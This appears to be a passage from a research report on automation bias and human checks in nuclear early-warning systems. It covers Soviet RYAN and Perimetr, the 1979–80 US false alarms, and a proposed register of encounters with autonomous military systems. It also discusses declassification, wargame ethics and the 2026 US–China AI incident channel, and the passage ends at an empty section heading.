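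The Soviet programme RYAN, named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", was a different kind of warning system. Officers of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, looked for signs that the West was preparing a surprise attack. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes a KGB catalogue of 292 such signs, some involving the White House parking lot. A 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB), which advised the White House, describes a KGB computer model meant to measure the balance of power objectively and warn when the Soviet Union had become dangerously weak relative to the United States.

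The model used more than 40,000 weighted elements. The board concluded that the Soviets were "highly dependent on a computer model" during the war scare, as quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*. If true, this would be the strongest historical support for the trust claim. But this is American advisers' judgement, and showing that a leader changed a decision because of the model's output would require Soviet records.

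A simpler possible explanation is that Soviet leaders accepted the model because its output matched what they already believed. A study by the CIA (1997) finds that Soviet fear of an attack was probably genuine, and that the KGB already thought the balance of power was turning against the Soviet Union. The officers who supplied the model's data had orders not to miss signs of a coming attack, so they had good reason to report anything suspicious, and the model's output could have reflected the leaders' own fears. To tell whether leaders trusted the model or only agreed with it, researchers would need cases where its output was reassuring and the leaders were worried, or the reverse.

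The available files aren't enough to settle this. According to the Nuclear Museum, most public information on RYAN comes from one defector, Oleg Gordievsky. The East German and KGB files that the Wilson Center describes mainly cover the years from 1984, after the worst of the scare. They also contain more about how officers collected signs than about how the computer used them.

Perimetr, the Soviet semi-automated launch system, has the weakest documentary record. The National Security Archive's short account relies on a book by the journalist David Hoffman. If the system lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit the order to fire. This kept humans in the process, but it is unclear what the officers could refuse. The coding should also account for motive. Soviet planners feared that an American strike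 would kill the leadership before it could respond, and they may have automated for that reason rather than because they trusted the machine.

### Findings that would weaken the claim

Regular, recorded overrides would be strong evidence against the idea that automation leads to excessive trust, particularly if they were as common after ten years as in the first year. It would also be strong evidence if officials asked for more human checks before any accident, as with the request for a separate test computer, or kept a slow cross-check even though it used up warning time.

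In another case, on 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. The radar had picked up a falling rocket body. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a White House memo written that day, Odom (1979) notes that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started an emergency call to the defence secretary and other senior officials. The officers on duty considered making the call but did not.

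Overrides are informative only relative to the number of warnings that staff could have wrongly accepted. None of the 147 possible threats in 1979 and early 1980 led to a third-stage conference. If the threats were independent and equally likely to mislead staff, the true rate of wrongly calling such a conference could still have been as high as 2 per cent (the upper 95 per cent limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/147)). At 98 possible threats a year, that would be about two errors a year. Showing that the rate was safely low would require many more years of records, and those would provide little evidence about the rate in a crisis.

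The claim would gain support if staff trusted a computer over their own sensors, or if officials removed a check on the grounds that the machine had never been wrong. Coders should look equally hard for excessive distrust, because staff who dismiss every warning will be right every time until an attack comes. Brown told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms cause a real one "to be ignored".

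### Gaps, memoirs and official accounts

American records are far more complete than Soviet ones, and China has released nothing comparable. Leaving out every decision with missing information would turn the study into one about the United States. Researchers can instead calculate the range of results that the missing information allows. If two of eight known Soviet decisions kept an independent human check, one did not, and the other five were unknown, the share that kept one could be anywhere from 25 to 88 per cent. A comparison with the United States would be worth reporting only if it held at both ends of that range.

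Memoirs fill some gaps but need corroboration. The best-known story of the November 1979 false alarm comes from Robert Gates, later the head of the CIA, who heard it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. In Gates's version, an aide woke Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then 2,200, and called off the alarm one minute before Brzezinski would have telephoned the president. NORAD's officers told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false. Both accounts could be true if the officers' doubts took several minutes to reach the White House, but only a timed record of the calls could show whether that happened.

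Officials also had reasons to make human checks sound reliable. Brown called the situation "very serious" in his memo to Carter but wanted to pursue the fixes "with a minimum of publicity". A 1980 White House memo, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume IV, National Security Policy*, objected to a study of the system because it might become an "analysts' amusement park". Coders should therefore give more weight to private documents from before an accident than to public assurances after it. Where the government has released only part of a file, they should mark what is missing and revisit the file if more is released.

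### What carries over to present AI

The AI Incident Database includes the alarms of 1979 and 1980, although neither involved software that learned from data. They are still relevant because a modern AI system would depend on the same kinds of sensors, cables and message formats. Misplaced test data or a faulty chip could feed it false inputs or corrupt its output. There would also be similar disputes over its budget, and duty officers would have similar rules about whom to call and when. Archives are a good source on these matters.

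Past false alarms are a poor guide to how convincing an AI system's errors would be. The officers of June 1980 could dismiss their data quickly because the numbers were absurd and changed from screen to screen. A machine-learning system's mistakes may be consistent and plausible, and a language model can add a fluent explanation. They may also be harder to fix, because engineers could block echoes from the moon with a specific filter, whereas retraining a model to correct one error may change its behaviour elsewhere.

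Cross-checks may lose some of their value too. Suppose two warning systems each give a false alarm in 1 per cent of some set of ambiguous situations. The chance that both do so at once is:

P(both) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here *p* is 0.01 and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong at once is 1 in 10,000. If ρ is 0.5, perhaps because both use models trained on the same data, it is about 1 in 200. The old American system compared the heat of a missile's engine with a radar echo from its body, two physical signals that rarely go wrong together. An AI that merged both into one score would prevent officers from making that comparison unless they also kept the separate displays.

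RYAN is the closest of these cases to a modern decision aid, because its model combined thousands of pieces of information into a judgement that no sensor could confirm. The model had 40,000 weights, which nobody could have checked during a crisis. RYAN is also one of the least documented cases, so researchers can't yet use it as a precedent for how leaders treat such advice. They would need a series of dated outputs from the model to compare with what Soviet leaders decided in the same weeks.

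## Recording encounters with autonomous systems

Historians of RYAN have to work with whatever files survived and became public. Researchers studying how states treat each other's autonomous systems can now start keeping a register of encounters between one state's autonomous or uncrewed systems and another's forces.

A register can show how often encounters with autonomous systems occur and how often they go wrong. Researchers can't learn those rates from the collision game, in which a deceived Blue vessel rams a Red ship. A register can also show how governments respond when the damage is real and their own public is watching. With enough records, it might show whether a system's autonomy changes that response.

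### The fields of a record

A usable record has at least these fields:

- place: the position, and whether both states agree on who controls the area
- parties: the states, and any company that operated the system for one of them
- type of system: the model, its weapons and its markings
- degree of autonomy: remotely piloted, following a fixed route, choosing some of its own actions, or unknown
- evidence of autonomy: the owner's statement, an examination of the recovered vehicle, its behaviour, or a guess from the model
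- actions: what each side did, in order and with times
- time to first human decision: for each side, the minutes from the start of the encounter to the first order that a person gave about it
- attribution: whom each side blamed, whether it called the act deliberate, and the date of every correction

Autonomy is the hardest field to fill in. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that outsiders can often see where an uncrewed system is, how it moves, what markings it has and sometimes what weapons it carries. They can't easily tell whether a person is steering it, how it would react to an attack, or even which state owns it, since several states may have bought the same model. The owner's account of a collision is weak evidence, because a government that ordered a ramming has good reason to blame the software. Readers therefore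 need to know what kind of evidence the coder relied on.

The time to first human decision needs a separate entry for each side. If an autonomous vessel is out of contact, its owner may not make a decision until long after the other side has opened fire. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre warn in a 2021 CNAS report that operators could not recall such a vessel even if their leaders wanted to end the fighting.

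Coders should enter each correction as a new, dated line and keep the old one, because governments act on what they believe at the time. Coders should also score each side's response on a fixed scale, such as 0 for watching, 1 for protesting, 2 for seizing or damaging an uncrewed vehicle, and 3 for using force against people or alerting nuclear forces.

### Coding public cases

The table below codes three well-known cases. The main sources are Cronk's *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* (2016), U.S. European Command's *Russian aircraft collides into US unmanned system in international waters* (2023) and Liang's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland* (2025).

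| Field | South China Sea, December 2016 | Black Sea, March 2023 | Poland, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | about 50 nautical miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines | international airspace, by the American account | Polish airspace |
| Parties | China and the United States | Russia and the United States | Poland and its NATO allies; Russia, by the Polish account |
| Type of system | underwater glider that gathers ocean data | MQ-9 Reaper drone | about 20 drones |
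| Degree of autonomy | fixed route | remotely piloted | unknown |
| Evidence of autonomy | owner's statement | the model | none |
| Actions | a Chinese crew took the glider; China returned it four days later | Russian fighters dumped fuel on the drone and one hit its propeller; US forces brought it down in the sea | Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three drones |
| Time to first human decision | not recorded | not recorded | not recorded |
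| Attribution | agreed, but not whether the crew knew what it was taking | Russia denies any contact | origin and intent both in dispute |
| Strongest response | China 2, United States 1 | Russia 2 (disputed), United States 1 | Poland and allies 2, Russia 0 |

In the 2016 case, the Pentagon said the glider was clearly marked and the Chinese ship ignored radio calls to return it. According to Xinhua's *China to hand over underwater drone to US in appropriate manner* (2016), China's defence ministry said its sailors had found an "unidentified device" and examined it to protect passing ships. Xinhua's English report also said China had captured the drone in "its waters". The Diplomat (2016) notes that the ministry's Chinese statement did not use that phrase. A coder who read only the English report could wrongly record the dispute as one over territory rather than property.

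The entry for the glider's autonomy comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook* (2016), which says the glider had just completed a pre-programmed survey route. A vehicle on a fixed route makes few choices of its own, so it barely counts as autonomous.

In the 2023 case, the two sides disagree about whether there was a collision. Meduza's *Russia's Defense Ministry denies collision* (2023) reports the ministry's claim that the drone crashed after an abrupt manoeuvre. Two days later the American military released U.S. European Command's *US Air Force MQ-9 camera footage* (2023), a declassified video it had edited for length. Film is better evidence than either side's statement, but coders should ask for the uncut version. If the Russian account were right, the score for Russia's response would drop from 2 to 0.

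The Polish case has the most competing explanations. The War Zone's *After Unprecedented Night Of Downing Drones Over Poland* (2025) reports that Polish authorities judged that the incursions were not accidental. NATO's secretary general declined to say whether they were intentional, and Russia suggested that the drones weren't Russian, according to Forecast International's *Poland, NATO Allies Shoot Down Russian Drones Violating Airspace* (2025). Belarus suggested that jamming had sent drones off course, according to *Russia Denies That It Launched Drones Into Poland*. EBU Spotlight's *Disinformation floods social media as Russian drones invade Polish airspace* (2025) found that pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. If Belarus was right, the incursion may have depended on what the drones' software did after losing its signal. Coders can't check this while the drones' degree of autonomy is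 unknown.

The reported number of drones also changed. Poland's prime minister first spoke of 19 "objects", according to The Moscow Times' *Poland Says Its Fighter Jets Shot Down Russian Drones* (2025), while Liang's later article gives 21. The night should still count as one encounter, because the drones crossed during the same attack on Ukraine and met the same air defence. Recording it as 21 encounters would greatly inflate the register's total.

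A fourth case shows why the register needs rules about what to include. In December 2020 an Indonesian fisherman pulled up an underwater drone more than two metres long and gave it to the police, who passed it to the military. NUS Centre for International Law's *South China Sea News No.89* (2021) reports that a social media account noticed that it resembled China's Sea Wing glider. No country's forces had encountered the drone at sea, and its shape was the evidence for who owned it. Finds like this belong on a separate list because they show where drones travel but not how states respond to them.

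None of the owners in the table did more than protest after losing a system. This fits the idea that governments tolerate the loss of a machine more easily than the loss of a crew. But three famous cases are weak evidence, and Russia could hardly have protested the loss of drones it said might not be its own.

These cases provide no evidence about whether autonomy changes how states respond. People were flying the Reaper, the glider was following a set route, and outsiders cannot say how the drones over Poland were being routed. At most, the cases can help show how states respond to uncrewed systems. They are still worth recording because CNAS expects a growing share of these systems to become autonomous, and researchers will then need earlier encounters for comparison.

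Guessing the degree of autonomy would be worse than entering "unknown". Suppose 20 per cent of the systems that coders label autonomous are really remotely piloted, and 20 per cent of those they label remotely piloted are really autonomous. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the response, the measured difference is:

(0.8a + 0.2r) − (0.2a + 0.8r) = 0.6(a − r)

Here *a* is the true rate of forceful responses to autonomous systems, and *r* is the true rate for remotely piloted systems. A real difference of 10 percentage points would appear as 6 points, and researchers would need nearly three times as many records to detect it.

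### Why quiet encounters count

In October 2023 the Pentagon announced that Chinese fighters had made more than 180 risky intercepts of American aircraft in two years. At the same briefing Admiral John Aquilino, the American commander in the region, said that intercepts happen every day around the world and that the vast majority are safe, according to Garamone, in *U.S. Accuses China of Conducting 'Centralized, Concerted' Campaign of Harassment of Aircraft*. But the Pentagon didn't give the total number of intercepts in the region, so we can't calculate what share were risky. It would be about 18 per cent if there were 1,000 intercepts in those two years, but less than 1 per cent if there were 20,000.

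A register therefore has to include encounters in which nothing happened. Japan already publishes notices of this kind for crewed ships. *Event Summary/Chinese Military Activities* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Defense, reports that a Japanese force spotted a Chinese intelligence ship about 120 kilometres from Miyako-jima at seven in the morning, then followed and monitored it. The notice also includes when the same ship last passed through. An officer could write a similar notice for each drone in a few minutes.

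Even a long run of quiet encounters leaves room for a serious risk. If none of *n* independent encounters escalated, the upper 95 per cent limit on the risk per encounter is the value of *p* for which such a run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 encounters this gives 0.0099, or about 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by *n* gives approximately the same result. The table shows what different true risks would mean if "escalation" is step 3 on the response scale.

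| True risk per encounter | Chance of no escalation in 300 encounters | Chance of at least one in the next 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 74% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 97% | 39% |

If the risk is 1 in 1,000 per encounter, 300 encounters are still quite likely to pass without an escalation, but states should expect about five escalations in the next 5,000. To bring the upper limit down to 1 in 10,000, the register would have to show about 30,000 encounters without an escalation. Most escalations would presumably stop far short of nuclear use, so these figures are not estimates of the risk of nuclear war.

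The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent and comparable with future ones. Three hundred meetings between the same two coastguards around one reef, in a calm year, provide much less evidence than 300 spread over many places. They are also weak evidence about what would happen in a crisis, when crews are tired and governments expect an attack. Researchers should calculate separate limits for calm and tense periods, even though the limit for tense periods will be high because records are so few.

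### Comparing drones with crewed ships and aircraft

To find out whether drones add to the danger, researchers need to compare drone encounters with otherwise similar encounters between crewed aircraft. The vast majority of crewed encounters end quietly, so three hundred quiet encounters with drones wouldn't show that drones are safer.

Comparing all drone encounters with all crewed ones could badly mislead, because states may send drones where they would rather not risk a crew. Suppose that 20 per cent of encounters near a disputed island lead to some use of force, compared with 5 per cent elsewhere, and that these rates are the same for drones and crewed systems. If 80 of 100 drone encounters take place near the island, but only 20 of 100 crewed ones do, force will follow 17 per cent of the drone encounters and 8 per cent of the crewed ones, solely because of where they took place.

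Researchers try to match each drone encounter with crewed encounters between the same states, in the same area, within a few months, on a similar mission and with similar weapons. Whoever picks the matches shouldn't know how the encounters ended. Researchers exclude drone encounters without a good match from the comparison and report how many they excluded.

A possible match for the 2023 collision is an encounter on 29 September 2022, when a Russian Su-27 released a missile near a crewed British RC-135W intelligence aircraft in the same area, according to the aviation news site Key.Aero (2023). The two encounters involved the same type of fighter and were less than six months apart. But the aircraft in the 2023 collision was American, not British, and a missile release is a different act from a collision. Both cases are also well known because they were alarming, so they can't show how often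 either kind of flight runs into trouble.

Researchers should match encounters only on facts from before the two sides met. Comparing drone collisions with crewed collisions could mislead, because a pilot may be willing to bump a drone but not an aircraft with people in it. Crewed collisions would then more often be accidental, which by itself could explain a milder response to them. CNAS notes that states may also provoke an uncrewed system to see how its software or operators react. A register is well suited to measuring how often drones are involved in incidents, but the collision game is better for measuring how a government responds to a collision, because researchers can keep the collision the same.

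Researchers need to make two comparisons. Comparing crewed with remotely piloted systems shows the effect of having nobody aboard, and comparing remotely piloted with autonomous systems shows the effect of autonomy. Because comparing rare outcomes would take thousands of records, as with the wargames, researchers should also count protests and damage in both comparisons.

### What existing registers get right and wrong

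The Pentagon's figures on Chinese intercepts show the problems of a list that one side controls. The Pentagon's *Department of Defense Releases Declassified Images, Videos* (2023) describes 15 of the 180 intercepts, with a date for each and a sea area for all but one. In 12 of the 15, the Chinese aircraft came within 75 feet. The Pentagon doesn't say how it chose the 15, so they may be typical or they may be the worst. The release also doesn't give the type of any American aircraft, so researchers couldn't use it for matching.

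The Pentagon also says there were more such incidents in those two years than in the previous decade, so the average yearly count rose at least fivefold. An increase that large probably reflects a real change in Chinese behaviour, but more American flights, more diligent reporting or a broader definition could explain some of it. Myers (2023), in *Chinese jets ramp up incidents with US aircraft, new videos show*, reports that officials called the incidents "coercive" and "high-risk" instead of the more usual "unsafe and unprofessional", and declined to list the criteria that separate the two. Without those criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether an older incident would qualify under the new label.

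Think tanks can combine sources, but they often start from the same announcements. *China's air and maritime coercion*, a record kept by the Australian institute ASPI, takes its account of the air incidents from the American release. Lists of incidents between Russia and NATO have a similar weakness when they depend on what governments choose to publish. If a government releases more cases before a budget vote or a summit, the lists will show a surge even if nothing changed at sea.

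The AI Incident Database groups reports of the same event under one entry, which is useful when accounts conflict. But it depends on public reports, so it won't include an uneventful encounter that nobody wrote about.

Militaries could learn about near misses through a system like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and air traffic controllers in the United States send NASA voluntary reports, often about their own mistakes, and NASA removes their names before publishing any. The regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. A military version could encourage drone operators to admit that they had lost control of a vehicle for ten minutes, even if no harm resulted. Voluntary reports can't show how often such incidents happen, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

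The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is the only one of these models that brought both sides' accounts together. Naval staffs negotiated it in two short rounds and avoided political publicity, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Each navy gave notice, usually three to five days ahead, of actions that might endanger ships or aircraft. The navies exchanged information on incidents through naval attachés and met every year to review how the agreement was working, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

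The channel still depended on political relations. In April 1980 the United States alleged six Soviet violations in eight days around the USS Harlan County, a ship it had sent to watch exercises in the Barents Sea, and protested to the Soviet attaché. After two more incidents, the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review meeting, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022). A joint register could likewise stop working when relations are worst, which is when its records matter most.

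CNAS concludes that the agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions but did not end them. Relations between the two governments also improved in the early 1970s, so the agreement may not explain all of the reduction. The agreement would be a poor guide to which drone encounters to record. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* argues that dumping fuel on the Reaper and flying in front of it would have violated the agreement if the aircraft had been crewed. A register limited to violations would therefore include that conduct towards a crewed aircraft but omit it towards a drone, so it could not be used to compare how the two are treated.

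The keepers of a register need to check separately for changes in reporting effort. If crews report 40 per cent of encounters one year and 80 per cent the next, the count doubles even if the number of encounters stays the same. Each year, the keepers could pick 20 days at random, go through the radar and ship's logs for those days, and work out what share of the encounters crews had reported.

If both sides keep lists, researchers can also estimate how many encounters neither side recorded. Suppose Blue lists 120, Red lists 90, and 60 appear on both. Blue recorded 60 of Red's 90, so it probably recorded about two-thirds of all encounters, which puts the total at about 180 (120 ÷ ⅔). The two lists together cover 150, which leaves about 30 that neither side recorded. The true number would be higher if both sides tend to record the same dramatic encounters and overlook the same routine ones.

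### The proposed agreement on autonomous incidents

In their 2021 report for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled partly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would agree on rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave when they meet other forces. They might also share information about deployments in disputed areas and set up a hotline for incidents. Horowitz and Scharre point to an older precedent in maritime prize law, which governed warships and privateers that were out of contact with their governments for long periods.

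The proposal partly avoids the problem that nobody can inspect a rival's software, because rules about outward behaviour, such as keeping a certain distance, only require states to watch what a vehicle does. Horowitz and Scharre also discuss lights, paint or radio signals that would show how autonomous a vehicle is. They acknowledge that a state could send a false signal, and that a signal others trust but misunderstand could be more dangerous than none. They offer all of these measures for further study and do not advocate any particular one.

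So far the proposal has led mainly to more study. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, reports in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* that it gave CNAS $100,000 to examine whether such an agreement was feasible, and that the project held a workshop with experts from companies, governments and militaries. The 2024 CNAS report offers draft wording and a sequence of steps. The United States and its partners would first declare rules for their own uncrewed systems, then seek small changes to existing agreements with China, and only then attempt something broader. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, still describes the agreement as a possible goal for negotiations, and judges that the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only "mildly".

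An agreement would help a register most if it included advance notice of deployments. If states announced how many autonomous vessels they were sending to an area and for how long, researchers could calculate encounters per thousand days at sea instead of only counting the encounters reported in the news.

Such an agreement might still leave out the degree of autonomy. The 2024 report advises states to agree only on things they can verify, and they can't verify whether a person is steering a vehicle. States could partly address this by sealing a record of each vehicle's control settings before it sails, publishing a digital fingerprint of the record, and opening the record after an incident. The fingerprint would prove that nobody had altered the record after it was sealed, but not that the record was accurate.

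## What secrecy and politics allow

A university can run the collision game without any government's permission, but a joint register of encounters requires two rival governments to open their logs to each other. Most of the other designs are more useful if officials provide old files, serving officers or a place in an exercise.

Money is a smaller obstacle than secrecy or politics. The Federation of American Scientists reports that operating, sustaining and modernising US nuclear forces will cost nearly $1 trillion over the next decade. Even a wargame with 2,900 players would cost a tiny fraction of that.

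### Which information is closed

The outline of American nuclear command is public, including who can order a strike and which sensors are used to detect missiles. War plans, targets, launch codes and weaknesses in the warning and communications systems are secret. Researchers can do without most of this secret information. They have a greater need for routine facts, such as how often the current warning system raises a false alarm, how long each step takes and what software the staff already use.

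Officials can release such figures when they choose to. Hart and Goldwater's 1980 report gave exact counts of NORAD's conference calls up to June of that year. Newspapers had already covered the false alarms, and that coverage probably made secrecy harder to defend.

Two governments may also understand the same question differently. Su and colleagues note that in China the term "nuclear command, control and communications" refers mainly to software and applications, while the American definition covers a whole set of infrastructure. Both could truthfully report that their systems contain no AI and mean different things. It is safer to ask about tasks, such as who or what first classifies a radar signal.

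### Requests for old documents

Anyone can ask a US agency to release a classified document, under the Freedom of Information Act or through mandatory declassification review. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, governs these reviews. The requester has to describe the document precisely enough for staff to find it. The agency should ordinarily decide within a year. If it refuses, the requester can appeal, first to the agency and then to an interagency panel.

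Actual waits can be much longer. The 1990 PFIAB report, the source of the claim that Soviet leaders depended on a computer model, came out in 2015, after the National Security Archive had spent more than ten years trying to get it.

The order also declassifies records automatically after 25 years, with exemptions for matters such as war plans still in force and current weaknesses in defence systems. Information classified under the Atomic Energy Act, which covers weapon design and some facts about the military use of nuclear weapons, has no automatic release date. On the 25-year schedule, a memo written in 2026 about an AI warning system would come out in 2051. Archives can therefore show how officials treated earlier machines, but records of how they treat today's AI will come out too late to matter.

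Because researchers have to describe a document to request it, the records they obtain are also biased toward famous alarms. They know much less about what to ask for when a radar upgrade simply worked. For the study of past warning systems, they should request the same kinds of file for every upgrade in the sample and publish a list of the refusals.

### Results from a classified exercise

Each paragraph of a classified American document carries its own marking, so the main result of an exercise can go in an unclassified paragraph. The Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review checks the text before release. Compilation is a harder problem, because officials may classify several harmless facts for what the facts reveal together. For example, an enemy might learn whom to deceive from the name of a command, the name of its software and the share of staff who accepted a false warning.

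Very little of the 24-cell test of a decision aid needs to be public, because a reader can recalculate its sign test from three numbers: how many cells escalated only with the aid, how many only without it, and how many acted the same way both times. Organisers should get written agreement to publish these numbers before the exercise starts, because officials who already know that a result is embarrassing will more easily find a security reason to withhold it.

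Organisers should also announce every test in advance, even if they identify it only by a number. Suppose an aid makes staff escalate, and each 24-cell test has a 43 per cent chance of detecting this, as in the earlier example. A ministry that ran three tests would have a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.43³) of getting at least one non-significant result, and could publish only that one.

### Invented systems with realistic error rates

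Researchers can avoid most secrets by inventing the warning system, but its error rate still has to be realistic. Otherwise they can't tell whether players trust it too much. The chance that an alarm is real is:

P(attack | alarm) = p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose the chance of an attack in a given hour of a crisis is 1 in 1,000, and the system detects 99 per cent of real attacks. If the chance of a false alarm in an hour without an attack is 1 in 100, an alarm is real only 9 per cent of the time. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, an alarm is real 91 per cent of the time. A team that believes every alarm is usually wrong in the first case and usually right in the second, so a war game that uses the wrong error rate could record good judgement as automation bias.

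Researchers who don't know the true false-alarm rate can run the game with rates of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, tell the players which applies, and publish all the results. Officials who know the true rate can then look up the results for the closest one. If the decision aid has much the same effect at all three rates, not knowing the true rate hardly matters. The drawback is that reliable estimates for all three rates take about three times as many games as an estimate for one.

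### Cleared outsiders and secret annexes

Outside analysts with security clearances can work on tests that have to involve a real system. The best precedent is the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), the public, abbreviated version of a classified report. Congress ordered an independent study of how the US government assesses these risks and uses those assessments to make strategy and policy. The committee published an unclassified report on the study's first phase before producing the classified one. In 2024 the National Academies released an expanded public version.

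The committee could discuss its methods openly. The National Academies explain that a reliable risk analysis needs a realistic and, in principle, complete description of all the ways the present could lead to the feared outcome. This is a demanding standard for claims about AI, since most scenarios describe only one path. The reference list in the expanded version of the National Academies report also shows who briefed the committee, including four members of the Joint Staff at the Pentagon in August 2022. Readers can judge the committee's reasoning about method but can't check its conclusions against secret evidence.

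The study shows that Congress can get outsiders access to officials, and that more can become public after the first release. But it was slow, with the committee already hearing briefings in April 2021, about three years before the expanded version came out. The committee also reviewed methods, which is less threatening to a ministry than an experiment on its own staff.

Analysts who hold security clearances accept a lifelong duty to protect what they learn, and the government can withdraw their access. The people most sceptical of a system may never apply for one. A panel for an exercise should therefore include at least one known critic chosen by an outside body.

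A public protocol with a secret annex would limit how much outsiders have to take on trust. The public part would be an ordinary preregistration, and the annex would contain the real system's name, its error rate and the details of the crisis. Before the exercise, the organisers would publish a digital fingerprint of the annex, which an analyst with security clearance could later use to confirm that nobody had changed the annex.

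The annex should also contain a long random string of characters. Without one, a rival who guessed the rest of a short annex could try every plausible error rate until the fingerprint matched. If security officers refuse to publish even a fingerprint, GAO or a congressional committee could hold the annex instead. The public would still have to take the cleared analyst's word that the secret crisis was a fair test.

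The Federation of American Scientists roundtable led to a related policy option, a dedicated testing regime for AI in nuclear systems that would also examine how people and software perform together. Participants said this would be difficult in practice because policymakers often don't know what current models can do and AI developers often don't understand nuclear operations. An annex would need authors from both groups.

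### Consent and command pressure

A commander can order officers to attend an exercise, but not to become research subjects. US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to produce generalisable knowledge, which includes a randomised test meant for publication. Most such research requires consent. For the Defense Department's own personnel, its Instruction 3216.02 also bars superiors from influencing a subordinate's decision to take part or being present when researchers recruit volunteers. If a study involves more than minimal risk and recruits people in groups, an independent ombudsman must attend the recruitment.

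These rules also help the researchers, since officers who feel free to refuse are probably also freer to reject the software's advice. But when the unit of analysis is a team, one refusal excludes the whole team. If 5 per cent of officers decline and each cell has five members, only 77 per cent of cells (0.95⁵) will have full consent, and a 24-cell test would lose five or six. Organisers can avoid this by asking for consent before they form the cells, then placing those who decline in cells outside the experiment.

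The planted false recommendation raises a separate issue because it deceives the participants. Federal rules exempt some harmless behavioural experiments from full ethics review, but those that involve deception qualify only if people agree in advance to be misled. Asking for that agreement could make officers unusually alert and hide the automation bias under test. The warning could reasonably say that some information in the exercise may be false, without hinting at the source. Every cell should receive the same warning, which may reduce errors but doesn't favour the human officer over the software.

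Researchers mostly can't pay officers to take the game more seriously. The instruction generally bars payments to personnel on duty, apart from modest sums for blood samples, so the cash bonus suggested for ordinary wargames wouldn't be available. A classified study of human subjects needs approval from the top of the department, and researchers still have to tell participants that it is classified.

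Surveys have their own approval process, under the Pentagon's Instruction 1100.13. A survey of one service needs that service's approval, while one that covers several parts of the department needs approval at a higher level. Retired officers are easier to survey unless the Pentagon is the sponsor. In that case they count as members of the public, and a survey of ten or more normally needs clearance from the White House budget office, after public comment periods of 60 and 30 days. A privately funded university survey of retired officers needs approval only from the university's ethics board.

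Britain's Ministry of Defence sends research on people that it conducts or sponsors to a single central committee, under its rulebook JSP 536. American studies go to review boards at individual institutions, and the Defense Department then does a further check. The British system should suit an exercise that involves all three services, because one committee can approve the whole study, but if that committee refuses, researchers cannot apply to another. Neither system applies to Members of Parliament, which is one reason Schwartz and Horowitz could survey 117 of them.

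### The US–China channel and dialogue

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the governments had already held a first AI dialogue within their trade consultations. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that the next round would take place on 27 November, again within the trade consultations. Neither government appears to have published an outcome by early December.

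The rules for the planned U.S.-China AI incident channel are mostly unknown. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements don't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Specialists cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect it to focus on serious cases, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. One of them, Paul Triolo, says both governments would first need to make their own companies report incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Another, Melanie Sisson, says news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

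The channel could give researchers dated records of incidents that at least one government took seriously. Even an annual total would be new information. But if the channel covered only serious cases, the records would leave out near misses and quiet encounters. Triolo thinks the channel's durability depends on how well it protects sensitive information, which makes publication less likely.

The US-China AI dialogue might help with tests of language models. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects the two sides to exchange practices for evaluating advanced models before release. Shared test scenarios would let researchers compare American and Chinese models on equal terms. But the talks are unlikely to lead to experiments on military staffs because they fall under a trade mechanism.

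Military talks are a better place to set up a joint register. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a working group on crisis communications met in Washington in early November and another met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters. The two militaries are also negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress has been slow because officials in the US administration disagree. If they finish it, asking them to add a field for uncrewed systems to their incident reports would be a small request, though asking them to publish the totals would be a much larger one.

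### Promises of human control

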